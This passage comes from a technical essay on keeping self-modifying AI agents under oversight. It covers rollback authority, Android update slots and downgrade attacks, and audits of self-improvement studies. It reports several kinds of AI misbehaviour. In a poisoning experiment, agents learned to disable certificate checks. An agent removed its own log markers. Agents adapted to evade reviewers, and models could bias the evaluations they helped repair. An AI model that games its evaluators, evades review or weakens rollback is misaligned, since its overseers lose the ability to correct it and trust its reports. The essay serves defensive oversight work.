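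The bound shows how much could be lost but does not keep the loss small. After 100 replacements at a tolerance of 0.01, the permitted loss exceeds 1, which rules out nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. Halving the tolerance each time, starting from 0.01, would keep the total for all replacements below 0.02, but tighter tolerances require much larger tests. With the previous section's planning formula and settings, the first bridge test would need about 8.5 million cases for a new reference exactly as good as the old one to pass reliably at a tolerance of 0.01, compared with about 85,000 if the new reference were better by 0.09. It therefore makes sense to replace a reference rarely, and with a version that is clearly better.

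If the original reference still runs, the tester can also compare the latest version with it directly. A version that passes this test at a tolerance of 0.02 has a total loss of at most 0.02, however many replacements came in between.

### What the cumulative bound assumes

The bound requires all the lower estimates to hold at once. Candidate tests and bridge tests must therefore share one error budget and one running count, which does not reset when the reference changes. With a budget of 5%, the bound holds with probability at least 95%. It applies separately to each protected ability and does not cover unmeasured abilities. Any error in the calibration procedure also affects the bound.

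The metric and the mix of tasks must also stay the same throughout, so the bound does not cover a change of criterion. Suppose the engineers replace *Q* with a new measure *Q*′ after adopting *A*<sup>(1)</sup>. The chain then contains *Q*(*A*<sup>(1)</sup>) with one sign and *Q*′(*A*<sup>(1)</sup>) with the other, and these need not cancel. Scoring *A*<sup>(1)</sup> under both measures gives the difference between the two scores, but that difference is not a gain or loss in quality.

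One way to handle this is to start a second chain. The engineers score the frozen original reference under *Q*′ and apply bridge tests from there. They can keep testing the old measure as a protected ability for as long as they care about it, so the earlier bound remains in force. If they stop, they give up that guarantee, and the outside authority should approve the loss as part of the change.

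## Keeping rollback outside the update's control

Rollback is for bad updates that pass their tests. Once such an update is in service, the new version writes many of the logs and status reports that people would use to find the mistake.

Suppose an agent fails 5% of its tasks, and its operators restore the previous version whenever the reported failure rate exceeds 8%. An update raises the true failure rate to 12%, but the new version recognises and reports only half of its failures, so the operators see 6% and don't restore the old version. If people instead check a random sample of 200 finished tasks and restore the old version when they find more than 16 failures, they will catch this update about 95% of the time. If an updated version still fails only 5% of its tasks, they will wrongly remove it about 2% of the time.

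An update might also change the rollback mechanism. Pu and colleagues warn that if the improvement procedure can modify auditing or rollback, later revisions may weaken that oversight.

### What rollback authority requires

Rollback authority works without the current version's help only if five conditions hold:

- The update cannot write to the stored copy of the earlier version. The agent's account should have no permission to alter or delete that copy, and neither should any tool the agent can direct.
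- The code that restores the copy is not part of what the update changed. Otherwise a routine cleanup could break the restore script, and nobody would notice until they needed it.
- The signals that trigger restoration do not all come from the new version. Operators can use sampled checks, user complaints or another company's transaction records. They can also treat silence as failure, so that the old version returns unless an outside check confirms the new one by a deadline.
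- The restoration covers everything the update changed, including memory, tools, settings and data formats.
- Someone has the authority and the credentials to stop the new version and restore the old one, without asking the new version for permission or relying on its account of events.

Operators easily overlook the fourth condition. An update might convert the agent's memory to a new format that the old version cannot read, so even a perfect copy of the old code would fail when it starts. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* therefore recommends storing a recovery package with each version, containing the old configuration, the versions of its tools and outside services, information about memory formats, and any steps needed to convert data back. It also recommends that operators test the recovery procedure in advance.

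### Android's two-slot updates

Phones have a similar problem, because a faulty operating system update can leave them unable to start. The Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates* describes a solution that keeps two complete copies of the system in separate areas of storage, called slots.

1. The running version writes the new version into the unused slot and leaves its own slot alone. It then checks the written data against hashes, or fingerprints, of the correct files.
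2. It makes the new slot the active one, from which the device will start next. The new slot gets a retry count, usually 3.
3. The device restarts. The bootloader, a small program that loads the operating system, subtracts one from the count each time it tries a slot that has no success mark.
4. If the new version starts, a program called update_verifier checks that its files are intact and then marks the slot successful.
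5. If the count reaches zero without a success mark, the bootloader marks the new slot unusable and starts the old version.

The new version marks itself as successful. According to the Android Open Source Project, the bootloader should never set this mark. But a version that cannot start cannot set it either, so the bootloader can restore the old version without help from the new one.

| Part of the mechanism | What controls it | Is it independent of the new version? |
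|---|---|---|
| Installing the new version | The old version | Yes |
| Counting failed starts | The bootloader | Yes, although a running system can reset the count |
| Reporting a successful start | The new version | No |
| Keeping the old version | Whichever version is running | Only until the next update |
| User data outside the slots | Whichever version is running | No |

The mechanism protects well against updates that fail to start, but gives little protection against a version that starts normally and then behaves badly, because the success mark shows only that the system started with uncorrupted files. At the beginning of each later update, Android marks the running slot successful even if the user interface keeps crashing, because the device is about to overwrite the other slot and the bootloader must not fall back to it.

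A device with two slots can go back only one version, because the new version erases the earlier one when it installs the next update.

Two details of the design would suit self-modifying agents. Android lets the new version run an installer before the restart, but under the old version's security policy, so an update cannot give its own installer extra permissions. Android also runs the file check before most of the system's services start, so those services can't make irreversible changes while a rollback is still likely.

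An agent's supervisor could use the same retry counter but take the success report from outside the agent. For example, it could automatically restore the old version unless an outside evaluator approved the new version's work within a day.

### Preventing a forced return to an old flaw

Anyone who can restore an old version can bring back its faults. The Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* describes an attacker who finds a flaw that gives control of a phone only until it restarts. The attacker uses that control to install an older Android version with a worse flaw, restarts into it, and then installs something permanent. From then on, the attacker can also turn off updates.

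Android's defence is a number in each system image, the rollback index, which developers increase when they fix security flaws. The device keeps its own record of the highest index so far, in storage that shows any tampering. The Android Open Source Project's *Android Verified Boot 2.0* states the rule that the device rejects an image unless

rollback_index[*n*] ≥ stored_rollback_index[*n*] for every *n*,

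where *n* numbers the separately tracked parts of the system.

This protection conflicts with two-slot rollback. Suppose the old slot has indexes 42 and 101 and the new slot has 43 and 103. If the device raises its stored values to 43 and 103, it won't start the old slot, so it has to keep the lower values until the old version is no longer needed. Android Open Source Project code for Android Things, a version of Android for connected devices, raises the stored values only when the slot has its success mark. But the new version sets that mark, so by reporting success it can also prevent a return to the old version. For an agent, someone outside the system should decide when to retire an old version.

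The Update Framework, a widely applicable design for secure software updates, addresses the same danger for software delivered over a network. The framework's *Security* describes a rollback attack, in which an attacker offers the client files older than those it has already seen. The client defends against this by refusing such files. An attacker can exploit this defence with a fast-forward attack, raising the recorded version numbers so high that the client rejects every genuine later update as a rollback. The version record therefore needs as much protection as the software.

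The Update Framework also divides authority among several cryptographic keys and requires a minimum number of signatures. If two of three keyholders must sign, an attacker with one stolen key cannot meet the requirement. Under the framework's specification, the most powerful keys should stay offline, and no automated key may be used for a role that clients ultimately trust for the files they install. For a self-modifying agent, this would mean keeping the keys that authorise a restoration off the machines where the agent runs.

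Even a sound design can fail in its implementation. *CVE-2022-29173* (2022), a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a fault in go-tuf, an implementation of the framework. The rollback check in go-tuf ignored metadata the client had previously trusted, so attackers could make clients install older software with known flaws.

Operators still need a way to bring back an old version on purpose. They can check that it has no flaw they have since fixed, then publish its contents as a new release with a higher version number. If an agent could order its own restoration, it might do so to remove a recent safeguard.

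### A fault that survived further improvement

Operators who find a bad update late may prefer to fix it with further improvement, since rolling back would discard useful changes. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested whether further improvement can fix an agent that has learned something harmful from the tasks used to improve it.

They wrote five programming tasks that involved fetching data over HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol. A program using HTTPS normally checks a server's certificate to confirm it has reached the right server. In the poisoned tasks, every test server had a certificate that failed this check, so a program could only succeed by turning the check off. A clean set was identical except that its certificates were valid.

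The researchers gave these tasks to three self-modifying coding agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine writes tools for itself, while the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents rewrite the instructions that guide their coding. After several generations, the resulting agents each solved ten new tasks three times. The new tasks involved ordinary public servers, and the agents had no reason to skip the check.

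Seven of the 11 agents that evolved on poisoned tasks wrote insecure code in all 30 solutions, and the other four did so in none. All eight agents that evolved on clean tasks wrote secure code every time. The four resistant agents were all versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine, running on two of the three models Roesner and Kohno tried with it. One model built tools that turned off the check but never used them, and the other, Claude Sonnet 4.5, built tools that kept the check on by default. With SICA or Hyperagents, the same Claude model wrote insecure code in every solution.

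SICA has a committee of three language models that reviews each proposed change, but the committee let the insecure instruction through. In one run, the part of the agent that proposes changes called the instruction a "security anti-pattern", and the reviewers only asked for simpler guidance. When the researchers added a reviewer that looked for security problems, it approved the first generation's change because strict checking would fail the benchmark, but it insisted on a safer version in the next generation.

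Roesner and Kohno continued evolving one contaminated agent of each kind on four different benchmarks to see whether the fault would disappear. The table shows how many of the 30 solutions were insecure afterwards.

| Benchmark for further evolution | Darwin Gödel Machine | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned tasks | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| The clean tasks | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark, plus one certificate task | 27 | 30 | 30 |
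| Tasks designed to penalise this fault | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean tasks had no effect because a program that skips the check also works with valid certificates. All three agents scored 100% on those tasks while still carrying the fault. The security benchmark failed because its certificate task did not mention HTTPS. The agent often solved that task without following the bad instruction, so there was little selection pressure to remove the instruction.

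Only tasks written with knowledge of the fault helped. Even then, SICA kept a milder form of the instruction and the Darwin Gödel Machine kept its insecure tool. Only Hyperagents removed the instruction completely.

For the attack to work, Roesner and Kohno had to change the Darwin Gödel Machine's own prompt, which originally discouraged benchmark-specific improvements. Most other kinds of fault they tried worked less well. They also poisoned every task in the benchmark, and a few bad tasks in a large benchmark might have less effect.

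The experiment did not test restoring earlier versions, but the results suggest it would have worked, since the original agents wrote no insecure code in a related set of tasks. The operators would have needed copies from before the fault appeared. In one Hyperagents run, the insecure instruction was present by the third generation, so keeping only the previous version would not have helped at the tenth. If a fault persists once it appears, and a test can detect it, operators can find the first bad version by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range, which takes about ten tests for 1,000 versions. They also have to remove the poisoned tasks, or the restored agent may learn the same behavior again.

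### Undoing one change and keeping the later ones

Rolling back many versions discards every useful change made since. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied whether an agent can instead undo a single change to its harness.

A change often destroys the information needed to reverse it. If an update raises a timeout from 30 to 60 seconds, the old value can't be recovered from the new one. Before making a change, the agent has to record whether the setting existed and, if so, its value. A recovery plan that works from one starting state may fail from another, so the researchers tested each plan from 50 starting states, 40 of them hidden from the model.

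The language model gpt-oss-120b proposed changes for 600 tasks and included a plan for undoing each change. Of these changes, 478 improved the harness as intended, but 197 of the 478 (41%) failed the recovery test. Performance alone would have given no reason to reject those 197.

The researchers then let the model revise each failed plan up to four times, without altering the change itself. The original recovery commands covered settings, prompts, tools and routing. With these commands and ordinary error reports, the model repaired none of the 197 plans. With more detailed error reports, it repaired 38. With ordinary reports but a larger set of commands, which could also restore files, network connections and the order of processing steps, it repaired 180. Most of the failures had therefore come from missing commands.

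In this design, the model writes its own recovery plan, which seems to break the condition that the code that restores the system should not come from the update. The verifier partly compensates by independently identifying which parts of the harness a change has touched and rejecting the plan if the model's list omits any of them. In a separate check, the verifier caught all 300 deliberate omissions and raised no false alarms on 300 complete lists.

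But a simpler method did better. In 300 new tasks, Sah and colleagues made one change, then a legitimate second one, and then tried to undo only the first.

| Recovery method | Successes when the second change affected a different part | Successes when it affected the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole earlier state | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore only the saved values that the first change had altered | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
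| Run the model's recovery plan | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

Restoring the whole state failed by definition, because it also erased the second change. The model's plans never succeeded in a case where restoring the saved values failed. So operators who can save the old values directly should do that, and have outside software restore them.

Keeping later changes is also not always desirable. If the bad update helped write or select them, they may carry its fault, and restoring the whole earlier state is safer.

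The experiment covered only a simulated harness. It did not model outside services or processes beyond the harness's control, and it offers no way to reverse permanent effects.

### Memories and actions that outlast the old version

Restoring an agent's code and prompts does not remove whatever the bad version stored elsewhere. *Safe Personal RSI* gives a small example from a personal assistant's memory. The researchers deleted an entry about a travel itinerary and confirmed that it was gone. After 11 minutes of inactivity, a new entry with the same information appeared. The original messages were still available, so the assistant could extract the information again. The test did not use the system's more thorough forgetting procedure.

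The same thing can happen with a harmful skill, such as the saved workaround for a permission check described earlier. Gong and colleagues point out that removing the original source may not remove effects already present in later skills and versions. Operators can trace these effects only if the system records which version created each memory, skill and training example, and what each was based on. With such a record, they can set aside everything that depends on the bad version and let the old version rebuild what it needs. If a model has already trained on any of this material, they need a copy of the weights from before that training.

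Restoring an old copy of the memory avoids this tracing but loses legitimate information. If a bad version ran for ten days, a copy from before then lacks everything users told the agent during those days. Operators may prefer to keep the users' messages and delete only the conclusions the agent drew from them.

There is little evidence about how well such repairs work over many versions. Pu and colleagues cite a survey by Chen and colleagues that found only limited evidence of repair across successor systems.

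Actions in the outside world are even harder to undo. A refund can compensate for a wrong payment, and a new password can make a leaked one useless, but no rollback can make people forget a private medical record an agent sent them. Under the *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* framework, operators should list the irreversible actions before they enable a new version and place stricter controls on them. For example, a system could hold each payment for an hour or require a person to approve it, so that operators can cancel it if they discover a fault.

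### Limited release

Operators can also reduce the damage by giving a new version only a small part of the work at first, which software engineers call a canary release. The same framework requires a canary release after a candidate passes its statistical tests and before it fully replaces the current version.

Operators can limit the share of requests the new version handles, the users it serves, the tools and data it can reach, the number of actions it takes, and the amount it spends. The right limits depend on what the agent can do. An agent that only summarises documents can safely handle a small fraction of real requests. If an agent changes records, operators may require approval for each action or use shadow mode, in which the system logs what the new version would have done but doesn't carry it out.

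The size of the release determines which faults it can find. If a fault appears independently in a fraction *p* of tasks, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tasks is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

For a fault that affects one task in 1,000, it takes about 3,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Those tasks will contain three faults on average, so the operators should be willing to accept three. If they aren't, shadow mode or individual approval is the better choice, although shadow mode can't show how people and other systems would have reacted.

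Before the trial, the operators have to set stopping conditions, such as a maximum error rate or a single unauthorised disclosure, and name someone with the authority to stop it. Otherwise they may explain away a bad result from a version they already want to keep. If they check the results every day, they also need fixed limits or a test that allows repeated checks, like the betting test described earlier.

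The new version must stay frozen during the trial, as it was during testing. If the agent learns from its work, the people running the trial can make its memory read-only or discard what it saves. If it has to keep learning, they should treat each resulting version as a new candidate, or use a separate method that accounts for continuous change.

The framework also suggests deciding how risky a change is before testing it. A change in wording might need only a short trial, while a change to payments or access to sensitive data might need a longer one and a person's approval. These are design recommendations, and the framework includes no tests of them on a real agent.

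A limited release can still miss a fault that does not affect ordinary work. An agent that turns off certificate checks will complete its tasks normally unless an attacker intercepts the connection, so its success rate during the trial will look fine. Someone would have to inspect the code to find the problem, and that may not happen until long after the trial ends, so operators need to keep earlier versions at least that long.

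## Checking a real system against the conditions

The conditions in the earlier sections lead to four questions about any system that changes itself:

- Who can write the tests? This includes anyone or anything able to change the graders, the logs they read or the tools that build them.
- Who sees the results? A proposer that learns more than "accepted" or "rejected" can fit later candidates to the tests.
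- Who sets the acceptance rule, and do they set it before the results arrive?
- Who can restore an earlier version without the current version's help?

It also matters whether the design enforces an answer or its developers only assume it. For example, an agent with no known reason to edit a file can still edit it unless it lacks write permission.

The table applies the questions to four cases. The first is the Self-Healing Harness, mentioned earlier, which lets an agent write rules for itself. The second is Ouroboros, a coding agent that edits its own program (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, *Ouroboros*, 2026). The third is the testing that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports for the model Claude Opus 4.6, and the fourth is the set of US rules for medical devices that change after approval.

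| Case | Who can write the tests | Who sees the results | Who sets the acceptance rule | Who can restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Healing Harness | Software outside the agent | The agent can read stored cases and look up a rule's status | The developers, in advance | Whoever runs the harness |
| Ouroboros | Other models review edits, but the agent's own repository holds the review code | The agent, including reviewers' objections | The owner, through a protected list of principles and a choice of modes | The operator, who also has an outside stop command |
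| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's staff, with extensive help from the model | Anthropic's staff and the model | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Medical device with a change plan | The manufacturer, under an authorised protocol | The manufacturer | The manufacturer proposes it and the regulator authorises it | The manufacturer |

### Rules that an agent writes for itself

In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Sina Tayebati and colleagues describe a system that keeps the model's weights fixed and lets the agent change only a set of written rules. Outside software scores the agent's work after each turn. If a score stays low for ten turns without a new high, or falls well below its best value, the software posts a notice. The agent can then look at what went wrong and write a rule, such as one to check a file's path before deleting anything.

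The rule takes effect at once, on trial, and becomes permanent only if it passes a gate outside the agent. The gate replays up to three earlier sessions that had the failure the rule is meant to fix, and up to two protected sessions, in which something worked. Scores range from 0 to 1. To pass, the rule must raise the targeted score by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions, and it must not lower any score by 0.05 or more in any session, whatever it gains elsewhere.

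Replay is impractical for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, because the gate would have to rebuild the whole environment each time. Instead, the gate checks the next three sessions and accepts the rule if the failure stops or its rate falls by at least 0.05. When there is no earlier record, the gate sets the earlier failure rate to 100%, so a rule passes unless the failure occurs in all three sessions. If the failure actually has an independent 50% chance of occurring in each session, a useless rule passes 87.5% of the time. This forward trial also has no protected cases. The gate accepted all 70 rules that agents proposed on Terminal-Bench.

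Across 16 runs, agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate accepted 1,244. Of the rejections, 383 came from replay. In 172 of these, the rule had not fixed its target. In the other 211, the rule had fixed its target but damaged something that previously worked. A gate that checked only the target would have accepted those 211 along with the 420 that passed replay, so a third of the rules it accepted would have caused measured damage.

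The true number of damaging rules could be higher or lower. The gate checked at most two protected sessions per round, so it probably missed some damage. But the agents' behaviour varies from run to run, so some of the measured losses may be noise. The gate compares several scores in up to five sessions, and one chance drop is enough for it to reject a harmless rule. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a second replay would give the same verdict.

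Each of the 16 runs had a matching run of the same agent without the harness. The average task score was higher with the harness in all 16 pairs, but the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in only two. In those two, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723 for GPT-5.6-Terra on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, and from 0.669 to 0.701 for Claude Sonnet 5 on customer-service tasks for a shop. If the harness had no effect and the pairs were independent, scores would be higher with it in all 16 pairs about once in 65,000 times. That figure overstates the evidence because the pairs share tasks and each used a single random seed, but luck alone is an unlikely explanation.

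The comparison still can't show that the gate helped, because the harness also gave the agent notices and a place to keep rules. Runs with the harness also cost 1.72 times as much. Tayebati and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate the gate's contribution, using a version that made every proposed rule permanent immediately, but they did not run it.

Testing rules one at a time also did not keep the whole set effective. With GPT-5.6-Luna on AppWorld, the harness's advantage fell from 0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks to −0.016 in the last, while the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The harness has a second check that retests all the rules together on stored cases, but it flags only drops of at least 0.05 in a single case, so it could not detect a smaller decline spread over many tasks.

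Several of the conditions hold by design. The agent's tools cannot edit the evaluator, the gate, the replay cases or the record of accepted rules. The developers fixed the thresholds in advance. Each rule is a separate piece of text, so operators can remove a bad one. The reported scores come from the benchmarks' own graders, which were not used to decide which rules to accept.

Other conditions hold only partly. The agent can read the replay cases, so it could tailor a rule to them. The gate reuses those cases but, unlike REUSE, keeps no total error budget. The agent's tools also let it retire rules, but the admission test covers only new ones.

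Above all, the design assumes the agent does not try to bypass the gate. Tayebati and colleagues say they do not defend against an agent that stores its behaviour somewhere else, manipulates the evaluator, or writes a rule whose harm no score detects. An agent that can run commands may reach files that its listed tools don't cover. It could do so without a hostile plan, just as the Darwin Gödel Machine agent removed its log markers in what looked like a cleanup.

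### An agent that edits its own core

Ouroboros can edit its own repository, the versioned store of its code, which contains its prompts, tools, memory handling and the loop that runs its tasks. Once it commits an edit, later tasks run on the edited code. The longest-running public copy, Hope, has been in service since February 2026. By 6 August, its history contained 1,085 self-modification commits.

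Before each commit, the software runs some simple checks and takes a fingerprint of the proposed edit. A panel of language models then reviews the edit against a constitution, a written list of principles for the agent. To keep the edit fixed during the review, the software checks the fingerprint again afterward and cancels the commit if anything has changed. In recent figures, the review blocked 63.5% of attempts.

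Reviewers only predict what an edit will do, and the commit path that Razzhigaev and colleagues describe does not compare the edited agent's performance with the old one's. A frozen version of the agent solved 86.7% of trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, about three points more than the strongest published rival. But that score measures the combined effect of many edits, so it does not show whether the reviewers accepted the good ones and rejected the bad ones.

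Some controls are outside the agent's reach. A supervisor program handles the operator's emergency stop command before the agent sees it, and the agent cannot raise its spending limit with its ordinary tools. Razzhigaev and colleagues recorded no case in which the agent resisted a shutdown. They also treat the choice of language model as a security matter, because switching to another provider's model could change what the agent refuses to do. Such choices go through the operator's private channel.

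The review code is less secure because it is in the repository. The owner chooses one of three modes. The strictest blocks all edits to the repository, the middle one protects the files that govern the agent, and the most permissive allows edits to those files if the panel approves. If the panel approved an edit that weakened the review, every later edit would go through the weaker review. Rollback uses a separate recovery path and needs no review. The owner should also check whether the agent can edit the code for that path.

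The agent also learns why the panel blocked an edit and uses the objections to plan further work. Pu and colleagues cite experiments by Huang and colleagues in which research agents told to evade detection adapted to detailed review feedback without retraining. Some of the agents' exploits also got past a separate panel. Even without such adaptation, each resubmission gives a flawed edit another chance to pass by luck.

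Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewing models can share the agent's blind spots. They add that only one of the two settings includes a review of the whole repository, and that Hope is a single case without a controlled comparison.

### Sensible changes that did not help

People can review changes instead of having models do it, but they also need evidence about the changes' effects. In *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) had the coding agent Claude Code work on 30 software issues. After each one, the agent reviewed its session and proposed changes to its own instructions and settings, 125 in all. The researchers chose which to implement and tested 12 changes on other issues from the same projects, usually running five sessions with the change and five without.

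Seven of the 13 tests were informative because, in each, most sessions without the change ran into the problem it targeted. Two changes eliminated the action they were meant to prevent, one reduced it, and four did neither. One successful change, a note naming the project's test command, stopped the agent from first trying a tool that wasn't installed.

Another change gave the agent an incomplete list of tests that were already failing and told it to attribute any other failure to its own edits. On an unrelated issue, the agent did extra work to check whether a failure was old in four of five sessions with the list, and in none of five without it. The samples are small, and Treude and Baltes deliberately chose issues where each problem could occur. Even so, most of the changes did not work, although all of them had seemed worth trying.

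### Models that help to test themselves

AI companies face the same four questions when they test a new model, although people decide whether to release it. Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that it had used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the model's own evaluation software, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers didn't intend, could influence the software that measures it. It also warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

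Anthropic thought the risk was small because its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason depends partly on tests the model had helped debug. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic admitted this circularity without resolving it. The objection is fair, but Anthropic did not rely only on its own tests. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research also examined the model.

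In its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, Anthropic also argued that the model could not undermine the assessment of its alignment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. That argument weakens as models improve. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR thought that some undesirable behaviour might remain undetected, and recommended studying more closely whether the model recognises tests.

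A model can bias tests it repairs even without bad goals. Suppose it solves 60 of 100 tasks, but faults in the grading software fail five correct solutions and pass five wrong ones, so its score is still 60. If the model investigates only failures, it fixes the faults that lowered its score and leaves the ones that raised it. Its score rises to 65 without any real improvement. People can make the same mistake. Checking a sample of passes as well as failures would expose it, and the company should rerun the previous model on the repaired software before comparing the two.

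An older model can also do the grading. According to the reference page *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 as a grader and transcript reviewer when it tested the later Claude Mythos Preview. This avoids having the new model grade itself, but an older model from the same company may share the new model's blind spots.

Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, share one underlying model, which was also tested by outsiders. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested it before its release in November 2026. But suspicions of being tested appeared more often in both versions' outputs than in those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It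 also draws on monitoring during training, internal transcripts and studies of the model's inner workings.

OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. Such tests are better evidence because OpenAI could not have used them in training. OpenAI also added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

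Companies still interpret the results themselves. For Opus 4.6, an internal team criticised the assessment, and Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer then decided which safeguards the model needed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data on each new model and then judges informally whether it has crossed a risk threshold. Mowshowitz considers most of these decisions good, but asks what biology result would have crossed the threshold. Unless the company answers that in advance, outsiders can't check whether it applied its rule or adjusted it.

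Peter Wildeford praised Anthropic's openness but called for independent evaluators with real authority (collected in Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 4.6*). Without that authority, outside testers can supply independent evidence but cannot stop a release.

### Products that change after approval

Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), first issued in final form in December 2024, covers when a manufacturer may change an approved AI-enabled medical device without a new review. The manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, describing the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and installing them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided that it follows the plan.

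The acceptance rule is therefore set before the results are known, and an update cannot rewrite it. But the manufacturer still runs the tests and interprets the results. The plan must also describe specific changes, so it suits a device that retrains on new scans better than an agent that may rewrite any part of its code.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn in use. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. For many high-risk uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

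Article 15 also requires developers to limit the risk that a learning system's biased outputs become inputs to its later operation. This covers a model that learns from its own mistakes as if they were correct. Neither article deals specifically with a system that can alter its own tests.

### Claims of a better improvement procedure

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claimed to have produced a better improvement procedure, and 23 of those reported some related comparison. Only four made the matched comparison described earlier, which runs the old and new procedures from identical starting versions with equal budgets.

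The starting version matters because some versions are easier to improve than others. In an example from the paper, any procedure gains 0.1 when it starts from version A and 0.8 when it starts from version B. If the old procedure ran on A and the new one on B, the new one would look eight times as good, even though the two are equally good. More data from the same run would not help, because the run never tries both procedures on the same version.

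MetaRSI, one of the four studies with a matched comparison, made two copies of a system and improved one with the original procedure and the other with the updated procedure. The original added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2.

Chen and colleagues also calculate what a system would report if none of its proposals were any better than the version it started with. Suppose that all the scores are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the system accepts every new high. The *n*th score is the highest so far with probability 1/*n*. With 99 useless proposals after the starting version, the expected number of acceptances is

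1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

If the noise follows a normal distribution, the reported score rises by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, with no real improvement.

Many studies lacked safeguards against such chance gains. Of the 90 studies, 60% tested the final system on tasks that were not used to select updates, 22% audited at least two complete reruns, and 19% used an acceptance rule that allowed for noise. In 14 studies the system changed its own evaluator, scoring guide or tests, and eight of those reported no fixed outside reference for the changes.

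An AI assistant did the first round of classification and overstated some of the evidence. A human coder checked a random sample, and a third reader sided with the coder in 174 of the coder's 177 disagreements with the assistant. In that sample, the corrected share of self-described recursive systems with a test on tasks not used for selection was 45%, down from 60%. The count of four matched comparisons comes from an independent classification. It includes only comparisons that the studies reported, so the other 22 procedures may also have been better than the ones they replaced.
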